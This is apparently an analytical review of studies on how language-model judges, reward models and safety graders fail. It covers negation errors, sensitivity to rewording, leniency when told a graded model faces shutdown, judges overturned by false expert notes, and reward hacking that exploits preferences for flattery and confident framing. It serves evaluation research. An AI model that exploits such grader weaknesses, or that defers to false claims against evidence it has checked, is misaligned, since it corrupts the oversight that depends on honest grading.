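Llama 3.2 1B roughly fits this description, with very high inconsistency and almost no leaning, although opposite leanings on different tasks could also cancel out. Qwen 2.5 3B does not fit, because it gave about four double "no" answers for every double "yes", and Hwang and colleagues noticed that it often defaulted to "no" whatever the question. Qwen 2.5 14B's 70.9% on toxicity probably reflects trouble with "non-toxic" in particular, since both the 7B and 32B versions stayed below 9% on the same texts.

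Larger models have trouble with negation too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) put questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" to models that had already answered the ordinary version correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60%, so both often repeated an answer that was now wrong, such as "Madrid". The large judges did far better than this on yes-or-no grading, so the failure on open questions doesn't fully extend to grading. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that six base models nearly always responded to a negation in some way, but were much less accurate on negated prompts than on positive ones.

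Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This suggests a way to separate the two explanations. Errors with negation should appear even on clear-cut items, whereas framing should matter most on borderline ones, where a small influence can change the verdict. Hwang and colleagues did not publish results split this way. The video game response was borderline, and both of GPT-5's rationales addressed the right question, so the contradiction looks more like a change in how much detail counts as "concrete" than a misread negation. But the researchers chose this example as an illustration, and it may not be typical.

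Some of the question pairs are also not exact opposites. For example, a response that gives a vague hint arguably neither provides concrete guidance nor avoids giving it. The negative questions were worded in different ways, using "not truthful", "non-toxic", "incorrect" and "avoid". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests "incorrect" and "not correct" on the same content, and warns that a question beginning "Is it not correct that" can invite agreement. A similar comparison on grading tasks would show how much the form of the negation affects the grades.

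*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reversed the meaning of a rubric criterion while keeping the medical response the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by Llama. The same model had answered Hwang and colleagues' paired questions consistently 83% of the time, so misreading "not" probably doesn't fully explain the result. When Bagaria and colleagues instead kept the criterion and swapped a response meant to satisfy it for one meant to violate it, the verdict reversed in only 37.7% of pairs, so the judge seems to have been poor at detecting changes in either the criterion or the response. Some verdicts that stayed the same when the criterion was reversed may also have been correct, since a response that never mentions exercise fails both "recommends exercise" and "advises against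 exercise".

Mishandled negation and default answers probably explain most of the inconsistency in the smallest judges. The remaining 6–8% in the larger ones comes from some mixture of framing, negation errors and questions that were not quite equivalent.

### Equivalent prompts and run-to-run noise

Rewording a question without negating it avoids this difficulty, but the effect is easier to confuse with noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

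Yagubyan then tried a second prompt template on ten of the questions, with 20 trials per template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes could be due to chance, because two sets of 20 trials can produce different majorities when a judge is close to evenly split. The second template also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the phrasing.

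Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the noise directly. They used 880 items with human labels and 25 judges, and sent each item to a judge four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement across the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. The average losses were:

- 18.1 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5
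- 5.7 points for judging whether a statement is factually correct
- 4.5 points for choosing the response that people preferred
- 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages

Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to be inconsistent. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Among newer models, the loss on coherence was 18.0 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 7.2 for Kimi K3 and 6.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The study included no OpenAI models.

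Subtracting the noise can also hide a real shift. Suppose a judge says "yes" to an item 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Two runs with the same wording agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and two runs with different wordings agree 48% of the time. Agreement falls by only 4 points, although the chance of a "yes" has moved by 20. If the judge always answered "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second, agreement would fall by 100 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any result where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 2 points on coherence, but it agreed with itself on only 74% of items, so the small loss is not evidence of stability.

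An earlier version of the benchmark was withdrawn, partly because one of its factuality templates reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". The scoring treated correct answers to the reversed question as disagreements, which made every judge look less stable.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared how consistently language models and people grade when the instructions are reworded. They wrote five versions of each grading prompt and gave them to GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of an identical prompt at near-zero temperature. Across the five wordings, it averaged about 0.40 over the different kinds of grading, compared with 0.80 for ten human annotators who also worked from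 the reworded instructions.

Randomness alone could lower agreement as much as rewording could. When the researchers kept the prompt identical and raised the temperature to 0.7, agreement fell to 0.39.

The wordings also differed in meaning. One prompt used the word "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. Kappa also counts a 7 and an 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement. These problems may explain why correlations with human ratings differed by at most 0.02 between the default prompt and the best one, even though individual scores changed a great deal.

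Rankings were less stable on some tasks. When a judge checked four models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, 43% of the models' rank positions changed between wordings, and Qwen3.6-Plus placed anywhere from first to last. On one set of everyday conversations, no positions changed. Each ranking used only 100 samples, so models of similar quality might have swapped ranks by chance.

Example verdicts in a prompt can make a judge accept more answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the example verdicts were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate was 20–30 percentage points above the human consensus. An equal skew toward rejection had no such effect. The skew may not explain the full 20–30 points, because the examples in the skewed set also covered a different mix of categories. In a comparison of prompts with a single example verdict, "yes" examples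 raised acceptance by only 5 points over "no" examples on one dataset.

### Rewording a safety policy

Safety judges often receive a written policy along with the record of what an AI agent did. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote the policy by changing its syntax, replacing words with synonyms or moving its exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning. From the rate at which verdicts changed after a rewrite, the researchers subtracted the rate at which they changed when the original prompt was rerun.

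| Judge | Verdicts changed on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Without the correction, GPT-5.4-mini would look about as sensitive to wording as Gemini 3 Flash, although most of its changes were noise. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model in the group, showed no sensitivity to equivalent rewrites. Rewriting the syntax had the largest single effect, changing 10.4% of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts beyond the noise. Moving the exceptions to the front had its largest effect on DeepSeek-V3.2, at 9.1%.

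Replacing a strict version of the policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of these judges' verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react to meaningful and meaningless policy changes "with comparable strength", but their own figures show a much stronger reaction to the meaningful ones.

Another rewrite, closer to an emphasis frame, described what counts as safe before what counts as unsafe. It pushed verdicts toward "safe" in three of the four smaller judges, but it also changed the default for unclear cases, so part of the shift may come from judges correctly applying a different policy. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes changed 2.5–10.5% of verdicts, mostly toward "unsafe".

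### Telling the judge what happens to the graded model

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, kept the submission and the question the same and changed what the judge knew about the consequences. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The responses included clearly safe answers, refusals, openly harmful answers, and borderline ones, such as an account of how household chemicals react that left out the safety warnings.

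Three judges labeled every response safe or unsafe under four conditions, producing 18,240 verdicts. In one condition, the system prompt mentioned no consequences. In the other three, it stated that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or that high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users. The table shows the share of borderline responses that each judge labeled unsafe.

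| Judge and benchmark | No statement | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
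| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The largest shift on the safety benchmarks was DeepSeek-R1-32B's fall from 33.1% to 23.3% under the deployment statement. On borderline responses, the average shift was −5.9 percentage points on HarmBench and −1.3 on WildGuard. Across all four response types, the detailed results for the two benchmarks give average shifts between −0.3 and −2.6 points, depending on the judge and the statement. The paper's summary gives −2.2 to −3.5 points, but its averages for Qwen2.5-72B match the HarmBench results alone.

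Some sensitivity to consequences could be reasonable. A judge that weighs the costs of its mistakes should label a response unsafe when the probability of harm exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Gupta and colleagues found that the judge was more lenient under both the threat of shutdown and the statement about deployment to millions. They had predicted leniency only under the threat of shutdown, which makes a false alarm worse and would justify more leniency on borderline responses, whereas deployment to millions makes a miss worse and should make the judge stricter. They suggest that training has given the models a general tendency to avoid conflict when the stakes seem high.

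All three statements began with "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described an evaluation, while the prompt without a statement only called the judge a helpful assistant. A simpler explanation might be that something the three statements had in common, such as the mention of an official evaluation, caused the shift regardless of the stated consequence. A prompt that described a safety evaluation without any consequences would test this.

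### Whether the leniency is statistically reliable

Gupta and colleagues divided the results for the two safety benchmarks into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, benchmark, response type and statement. They report that 58 cells showed leniency or no change, which would happen less than one time in a thousand if both directions were equally likely. Their detailed results, however, show 56 such cells, 46 with fewer unsafe verdicts and 10 with no change. Excluding the unchanged cells, 46 of 62 were lenient, still well above half.

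The comparisons are also not independent, which is a bigger problem. The three statements share one set of baseline verdicts, so if a judge happened to label unusually many responses unsafe in that run, all three comparisons would appear more lenient. Averaging the three statements leaves 24 comparisons, of which 17 were more lenient, 5 were stricter and 2 showed no change. The same kind of test then gives a probability of about 0.008. Even this somewhat overstates the evidence, because all three judges graded the same responses. The leniency also comes mostly from HarmBench, where all 11 comparisons that changed were more lenient. On WildGuard, 6 were more lenient and 5 were stricter.

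The researchers did not rerun identical prompts to measure noise, and DeepSeek-R1-32B ran at a temperature of 0.6. If one verdict in ten changed at random between runs, the unsafe rate for 150 responses would typically move by about 2.6 points. The 9.8-point fall is well above that, but many of the smaller shifts are not. Separate tests on five of the largest shifts found each one significant, but testing results chosen for their size makes chance findings look stronger. There is reasonably good evidence that these statements made three older judges more lenient on borderline HarmBench responses, but the evidence for a general effect is weak.

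### The search of the judge's reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched this text for words about retraining, shutdown, deployment or stakes, and report no matches in 4,560 verdicts. They conclude that the statements affected the judge without leaving any trace in its reasoning. Similarly, in the label experiments, most explanations did not mention labels that had changed the verdict.

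But a keyword search is a weak test, because a judge could write "this model might be punished for a low rating" without using any of the listed words. The absence of matches is also suspicious, because the list includes ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should occasionally appear in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may have failed, or some of the reasoning may have been missing. The detailed results cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts. Running the same search on text known to mention the consequences would show whether it works.

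Most of the 4,560 verdicts would also have been the same without the statement, so there was no influence for their reasoning to reveal. In a better test, people would compare the reasoning for the responses whose verdicts changed with the reasoning from the run without a statement. This could show whether the judge had started to describe the same borderline content as merely informational, even if it never mentioned the consequences.

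## Experiments with graders that can check the evidence themselves

The judges in the previous experiments mostly had to decide from the text they were given. An agentic judge can query a database, rerun tests or look up a web page, so a misleading note should affect its judgment less.

Tools make judges more accurate when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether AI agents had succeeded in 516 recorded attempts at searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. They scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of actual successes a judge passes with the share of its passes that are correct. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's score from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77.

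### A false note from an expert

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether tools also protect a judge from a misleading note. They used Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge had the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, along with tools for inspecting the result. It graded about 980 attempts from five datasets:

- Postgres, Filesystem and Deep Search, the parts of AJ-Bench that cover databases, files and web research
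- Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks
- SWE-Bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs

Automatic checks determine the correct verdicts for four of these. The Deep Search labels come from human annotators, so they are more open to dispute.

Each judge first graded an attempt three times without a note, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then added a note that contradicted this verdict and took the majority of three more runs. If the judge had passed the attempt, the note stated that a domain expert had reviewed it and "determined with confidence" that some requirements were unmet. If the judge had failed it, the expert had supposedly found that the agent met every requirement.

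The main measure is

harmful flip rate = correct verdicts that became wrong / correct verdicts without the note

For example, Opus 4.7 judged 61 Postgres attempts correctly when it saw no note. With the false note, it misjudged 29 of them (48%).

| Judge | Postgres | Filesystem | Deep Search | Terminal-Bench | SWE-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 40% |
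| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 17% |

Brown and colleagues say in their summary that up to 40% of correct verdicts were overturned. The 40% figure is Opus 4.7's average across the datasets. Some individual results are higher, although the 77% for Qwen3-235B comes from only 47 verdicts.

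Without a note, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge, at 76%, slightly ahead of the other three. But if a false note had accompanied every verdict it got right, its accuracy would have fallen to 47%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy would have fallen only from 75% to 67%. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the attempts in Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, so it may have resisted some of the failure notes there because it favored its own work. But false notes also overturned few of its correct verdicts on Filesystem, where the attempts came from a variety of models. Newer versions of both Claude judges have since been released.

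The notes contradicted the judge whether it was right or wrong, so some of them were true. Sonnet 4.6 made 81 helpful flips and 78 harmful ones, so its overall accuracy barely changed. Opus 4.7 made 150 helpful flips and 287 harmful ones. About a third of the helpful flips across the four judges came from better investigation. In one case, an agent claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favorites, but the website blocked the judge from seeing the list. Without a note, the judge assumed the claim was plausible. With a note stating that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film wasn't on the list.

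### A weaker note, and the missing baseline

The expert note was deliberately blunt. Brown and colleagues also tried a mild note, in which someone who had "only skimmed this quickly" thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over the judges and datasets, the mild note overturned 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the expert note.

Some of these flips would have happened without any note. If a judge is right about a difficult attempt 70% of the time, the majority verdict from a second set of three runs will be wrong 22% of the time by chance alone. If the judge is right 90% of the time, this falls to 3%. The researchers report no second set of runs without a note, so this background rate is unknown.

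The mild note's 11%, however, includes both chance and any effect of the note, so chance probably accounts for no more than about 11 of the expert note's 31 percentage points. The expert note clearly changes verdicts. The evidence that the mild note does so is much weaker, because chance could explain a large part of its 11%.

### The database migration

In one Postgres task, an agent had to add 200 customers to a company's database. Without a note, the judge counted the new rows and found all 200. It checked that their ID numbers ran from 60 to 259, continuing from the existing customers, and that every row had the required support representative and an empty fax field. It also looked up several email addresses. It passed the attempt with 99% confidence.

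In another run, a note told the judge that an expert had verified that the agent definitely did not succeed. The judge made the same checks and got the same results. It wrote that the database evidence was clear, then counted the records again to try to reconcile this with the expert's claim, and the count was still right. But the judge marked the attempt as a failure with 70% confidence, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence". It listed the expert's statement as evidence and noted that this contradicted the database.

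The expert objected without naming a fault, and the judge had checked the requirements one by one. The expert might still have noticed a requirement that the judge overlooked, so the objection could justify somewhat lower confidence in a pass, but hardly a fail.

### Which features of the note matter

A pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse for comparing similar notes. Brown and colleagues therefore gave Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts and a checklist of seven or nine kinds of error, and counted how many it marked as present. They measured each note's effect as

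effect = (errors marked with note − errors marked without) / (errors on the list − errors marked without)

The notes named every error on the list. If a judge marks two of seven errors without a note and four with a note, the effect is 40%, because it marked two more errors out of a possible five.

| What varied | Effect of each version |
|---|---|
| Assertion or request | States that the errors are present: 65%; asks the judge to check for them: 24% |
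| Source | Domain expert: 80%; reviewer: 69%; no source: 62%; automated checker: 54%; earlier language-model judge: 38% |
| Certainty | "Definitely": 62%; "likely": 41%; "appearing to": 35%; "possibly": 22% |
| Placement | System prompt: 77%; user message at the end: 66%; one of the agent's own turns: 43% |

An assertion had nearly three times the effect of a request. The source mattered too, but an assertion with no source still had a large effect. Repeating the note in 25 of the agent's turns had no more effect than adding it to one.

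These percentages measure influence rather than error. All the attempts had failed and the checklist had no answer key, so some of the additional marks may have been correct. A note that lists possible errors may also help a judge find them, which could explain part of the effect of a simple request to check.

The figure for an earlier language-model judge is the most relevant to diagnostic momentum. Sonnet 4.6 gave such a judge less weight than it gave a human expert, but the judge's verdict still closed more than a third of the gap. An automated pipeline that passes verdicts from one judge to the next therefore can't rely on tools to stop an early mistake from spreading.

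### Deferring, inventing and stopping early

Brown and colleagues sorted the harmful flips into three types by comparing each run with the same judge's run without the note.

In over-trust, the judge investigates about as well as before and reaches the correct conclusion, but changes its verdict to match the note, as in the database migration. Over-trust also includes cases in which the judge interprets the same fact more harshly. One agent's web research described a Chinese fiddle in a museum as a "huqin", but the museum calls it an "erhu", which is a type of huqin. The judge accepted the agent's description in two of three runs without a note, but called it incorrect in all three runs with a note asserting failure.

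In the type the researchers call hallucination, the judge invents support for the note. In one case, the judge confirmed that an agent had correctly sorted nine files by size. It then argued that the agent had worked in a backup folder and that the real test would check a different location, even though the judge had just run a command showing that this folder was the one under evaluation.

In under-investigation, the judge stops checking at the first sign that the note is right. One agent had to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but built its own 12-row tables and analyzed those. Without a note, the judge made 30 tool calls, found the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. After reading a note that said an expert had found the work complete, it made 11 calls and never queried the real tables. It noticed that the agent seemed to have created its own data, dismissed this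 as minor, and rated the work 95% complete.

Over-trust accounted for 75% of Opus 4.7's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet 4.6's. (The paper sometimes calls Opus 4.7 "Opus 4.6".) Under-investigation accounted for only 11% of the two Claude judges' combined harmful flips. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly across the three types.

A panel of three language models assigned these labels, and it was not very reliable. Three people separately labeled 97 of the flips, and the panel's majority label matched theirs on 74%. The people classified 73% as over-trust, 18% as under-investigation and 9% as hallucination. The panel found hallucination in 26 cases and the people found it in nine, so the published shares for hallucination are probably too high. One panel member, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the people only 34% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among three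 labels. The conclusion that over-trust is the most common type is still well supported, but the contrast between the Claude judges and the others is less certain.

The paper's subtitle describes all this as confirmation bias, but that term fits some cases better than others. It fits the judge that stopped at the 12-row tables, which quit looking once it found support for what it suspected, and the huqin verdict, which is a biased reading of an ambiguous fact. It fits the migration case less well, because there the judge acknowledged that the evidence pointed against the note but deferred to authority.

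Language models can show confirmation bias in their choice of tests. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) gave eleven models a sequence of three numbers that fits a hidden rule and let them test others. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers", and a model that sees 2, 4, 6 guesses "consecutive even numbers". Testing 8, 10, 12 can't expose the mistake, because that sequence fits both rules. Testing 1, 2, 3 would expose it, because that sequence fits only the real rule. The models often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess. Instructions to counter this raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56%. Such instructions might help a judge that stops checking too early, but a judge that defers despite already having the decisive evidence has a different problem.

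### More investigation, more flips

A false note did not always have less effect when a judge checked more thoroughly. For GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, runs with more turns had fewer harmful flips (correlations of −0.27 and −0.12). For the Claude judges, such runs had more (0.21 for Opus 4.7 and 0.23 for Sonnet 4.6). Brown and colleagues conclude that asking these judges to check more thoroughly would not solve the problem.

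The correlations do not show that longer investigations cause flips. The judges decided how long to investigate, and several things could make a run both longer and more likely to flip. A difficult attempt takes longer to check and leaves more room for doubt. The five datasets also differ in investigation length and flip rate. The conflict between the note and the evidence may also lead to further checks, as in the migration case, where the judge recounted the records only because the expert disagreed. The conflict would then cause both the extra checks and the flip. The correlations are also weak, and the number of turns accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether a Claude verdict flipped.

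Shi and colleagues varied the limit on how many turns a grader could take to investigate. DeepSeek-V3.2 became more accurate as the limit rose, with the largest gains when the limit was low. But the prompts had no misleading note. Repeating the experiment with a false note would show whether more investigation then helps, harms or makes no difference.

### When the evidence settles the question

Brown and colleagues suggest that a note has less influence when a judge can verify the answer directly, for example by running tests. Sonnet 4.6 fits this pattern, since its flip rate was lowest on SWE-Bench, but GPT-OSS-120B flipped 36% of its correct verdicts on SWE-Bench and only 6% on Deep Search, where the evidence is much less clear-cut.

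Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, provide better support for the idea. They tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and gave them tools for reading files. In one task, a model wrote the ruling in a real US Supreme Court case after one side's lawyer had misstated a procedural fact, such as how the lower court had ruled. The case record contained the correct fact, and only 2.9% of the rulings repeated the error. Some models may have remembered the case instead of checking the record.

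In another task, models read a research paper and four reviews of it, then decided whether a conference should accept the paper. Three vague reviews opposed the conference's actual decision, and one detailed review supported it. No document can settle whether a paper deserves to be accepted, the way a court record can settle how a lower court ruled. The models sided with the vague majority in 48% of decisions, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. This overstates the influence of the reviews, because models that read only the paper disagreed with the conference 31% of the time. The reviews added about 17 percentage points on average, with the largest increase, 47 points, for GLM-5.3 and none for Claude Opus 5.

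Opus 5's result is encouraging because its predecessor was the judge most affected by the expert note. But a vague review is much weaker than a confident verdict from an expert, so this result doesn't show that Opus 5 would resist such a note.

Newer models can still act against evidence they have found, at least when they are doing the work themselves. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) had agents finish or inherit correct work, then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agents damaged the work in 12.5% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 did so in about 20%, and in more than half of those it had first cited evidence that the work was sound. This resembles a judge's over-trust, but the agents could not access the facts that would have disproved the accusation, so they had more reason for doubt than the judge that counted 200 rows.

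Wording can also influence a model that has been given good evidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models answered health questions using documents supplied with the prompt. Questions that presupposed a wrong answer made the models less accurate, and this often happened even when the documents were helpful.

The claims of the agent under review seem to matter less. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a critic model inspected coding agents' work and sent back its findings so the agents could make repairs. Some versions of the critic started from the task's requirements, while in others the agent's own assumptions and claims also guided the checks. In three of four comparisons, the versions that started from the requirements improved the agents' final success rate by 1.0 to 1.5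 percentage points more than the others did. In the fourth, they improved it by 2.2 points less. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that the claims misled the critic. The claims were also not deliberately false, so this was a much milder test than the one with the expert note.

### Notes claiming failure and notes claiming success

The expert notes came in matching versions, so Brown and colleagues could compare the two directions. The table shows how often a false note of each kind overturned a correct verdict, with the four judges combined.

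| Dataset | Good work failed after a note claiming failure | Bad work passed after a note claiming success |
|---|---|---|
| Postgres | 61% | 34% |
| Deep Search | 53% | 14% |
| Filesystem | 50% | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 28% | 5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 21% | 36% |

Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success on four of the five datasets. With SWE-Bench excluded, this was true of every judge. With it included, Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B were slightly more vulnerable to claims of success, because SWE-Bench supplies about half of the attempts.

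Part of the asymmetry may be logical. A single observed fault disproves the claim that an agent met every requirement, but no number of successful checks can quite disprove the claim that it missed one, because the judge may have overlooked something. A judge that reasons well should therefore find a false claim of failure harder to dismiss than a false claim of success, although this doesn't justify failing good work half the time.

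The researchers offer two tentative explanations for the reversal on SWE-Bench. The judges may have seen this widely used benchmark in training. The agents' records also contain tests that passed, which support a claim of success and make a claim of failure harder to accept.

These results count against the belief that framing mainly inflates scores. Suppose half of 100 Deep Search attempts are good and a judge would grade them all correctly without a note. If every attempt carried a claim of success, the judge would pass 57. If every attempt carried a claim of failure, it would pass only 23 or 24. With the two kinds of note distributed at random, it would pass about 40, so the net effect would be to make the agents look worse than they are. (This assumes that a note has no effect when it agrees with the judge.)

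In practice, notes claiming failure and notes claiming success are unlikely to be equally common. A first-pass filter that flags suspicious work mostly adds claims of failure, while an agent usually reports success in its closing summary. Whether scores in a benchmark or safety evaluation end up too high or too low would then depend more on where the notes come from than on which kind influences the judge more.

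## Studies of reward models and debate judges

Researchers wrote the misleading text in the experiments with false notes, but in training the model being graded writes the text, and it can learn to exploit a bias that nobody had noticed.

### How a labeler's taste becomes part of the reward

Developers usually fit a reward model to pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, a labeler (a person or another model) has chosen the better response. The reward model gives each response a number, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two numbers into the probability of a choice:

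P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers either one is 50%, and a response with a reward 1 point higher than the other's has a 73% probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to match these probabilities to the labelers' choices as closely as possible.

The formula doesn't separate quality from taste. Suppose labelers who can't easily check the answers choose a correct answer over an equally confident wrong one 60% of the time, and a confident answer over an equally correct hesitant one 65% of the time. The formula then gives a reward of ln(60/40), or 0.41, for being correct and ln(65/35), or 0.62, for sounding confident. If the two rewards add, a confident wrong answer gets a higher reward than a hesitant correct one.

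Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs of responses from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. The structured responses may also have been better in other ways, but a reward model can't determine from the choices alone which feature led to them.

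A reward model can also turn a mild preference among labelers into a fixed rule. In the invented example, the model always scores the confident answer above an equally correct one, although 35% of labelers would have chosen the other.

### What reward models prefer

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models and three judges on pairs in which GPT-4o had rewritten a response to exaggerate one feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. People also compared 100 pairs for each feature. On average, reward models were more likely to prefer a response with more of the feature (correlation 0.36), while people were slightly less likely to prefer it (−0.12). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. People and reward models were much closer on structure, so the models' preference for it is harder to call a mistake.

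By 2023, researchers had documented sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's stated opinions, and they suspected that labelers' preferences had encouraged it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes later work by Wen and colleagues as showing that training models on human ratings can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models favored flattering answers about as much as people did, but the judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

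Reward models also penalize expressions of doubt, as many judges do. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, most of them near the top of a standard leaderboard, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the added doubt than with it. When they added doubt only to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

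A stated doubt can be fair evidence that an answer is wrong, but in training, a model gets the same reward for leaving the doubt out whether or not the answer is right.

### A worked example of selection

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct, 20% are confidently framed, and correctness and framing are unrelated. Quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is quality plus 1.5 for confident framing, roughly the ratio of the two rewards in the labeling example.

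| Answers generated | Chosen answers confidently framed | Chosen answers correct | Average reward | Reward minus quality | Correct with an unbiased grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 30% |
| 4 | 59% | 53% | 1.42 | 0.89 | 76% |
| 16 | 97% | 66% | 2.11 | 1.46 | >99% |
| 64 | 100% | 98% | 2.48 | 1.50 | 100% |

The gap between reward and quality is always 1.5 times the share of confident answers. With 16 answers to choose from, nearly all the selected answers are confident and a third are wrong, although the pool almost always includes a correct one. Quality recovers with 64 answers because the pool then nearly always includes one that is both confident and correct.

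If the bonus were 0.5, every correct answer would outscore every wrong one, and the bias would not reduce accuracy. Confident framing would still become more common among the chosen answers, reaching 63% at n = 16.

The result is worse if confident answers are less likely to be correct. Suppose 5% of confident answers and about 36% of hesitant ones are correct, which keeps the overall rate at 30%. With the bonus at 1.5 again, selecting from 4 answers raises accuracy to 38%, but selecting from 16 lowers it to 18%, worse than picking at random. Gao and colleagues reported a similar rise and fall in 2023. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarizes their work as showing that optimizing a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the score from a more trusted one.

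Unlike best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged, training makes the winning kind of answer more common, so the next round starts with more than 20% of answers confidently framed.

### Errors that training seeks out

A test on a fixed set of answers measures how often a grader errs on those answers. Training a model on the grader's scores changes the answers the model gives, and can make answers that the grader misjudges more common.

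In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a rubric. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers as a panel, but their grades were not used in training. Before training, in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical answers, GPT-4o-mini marked a criterion as met when most of the panel marked it as unmet.

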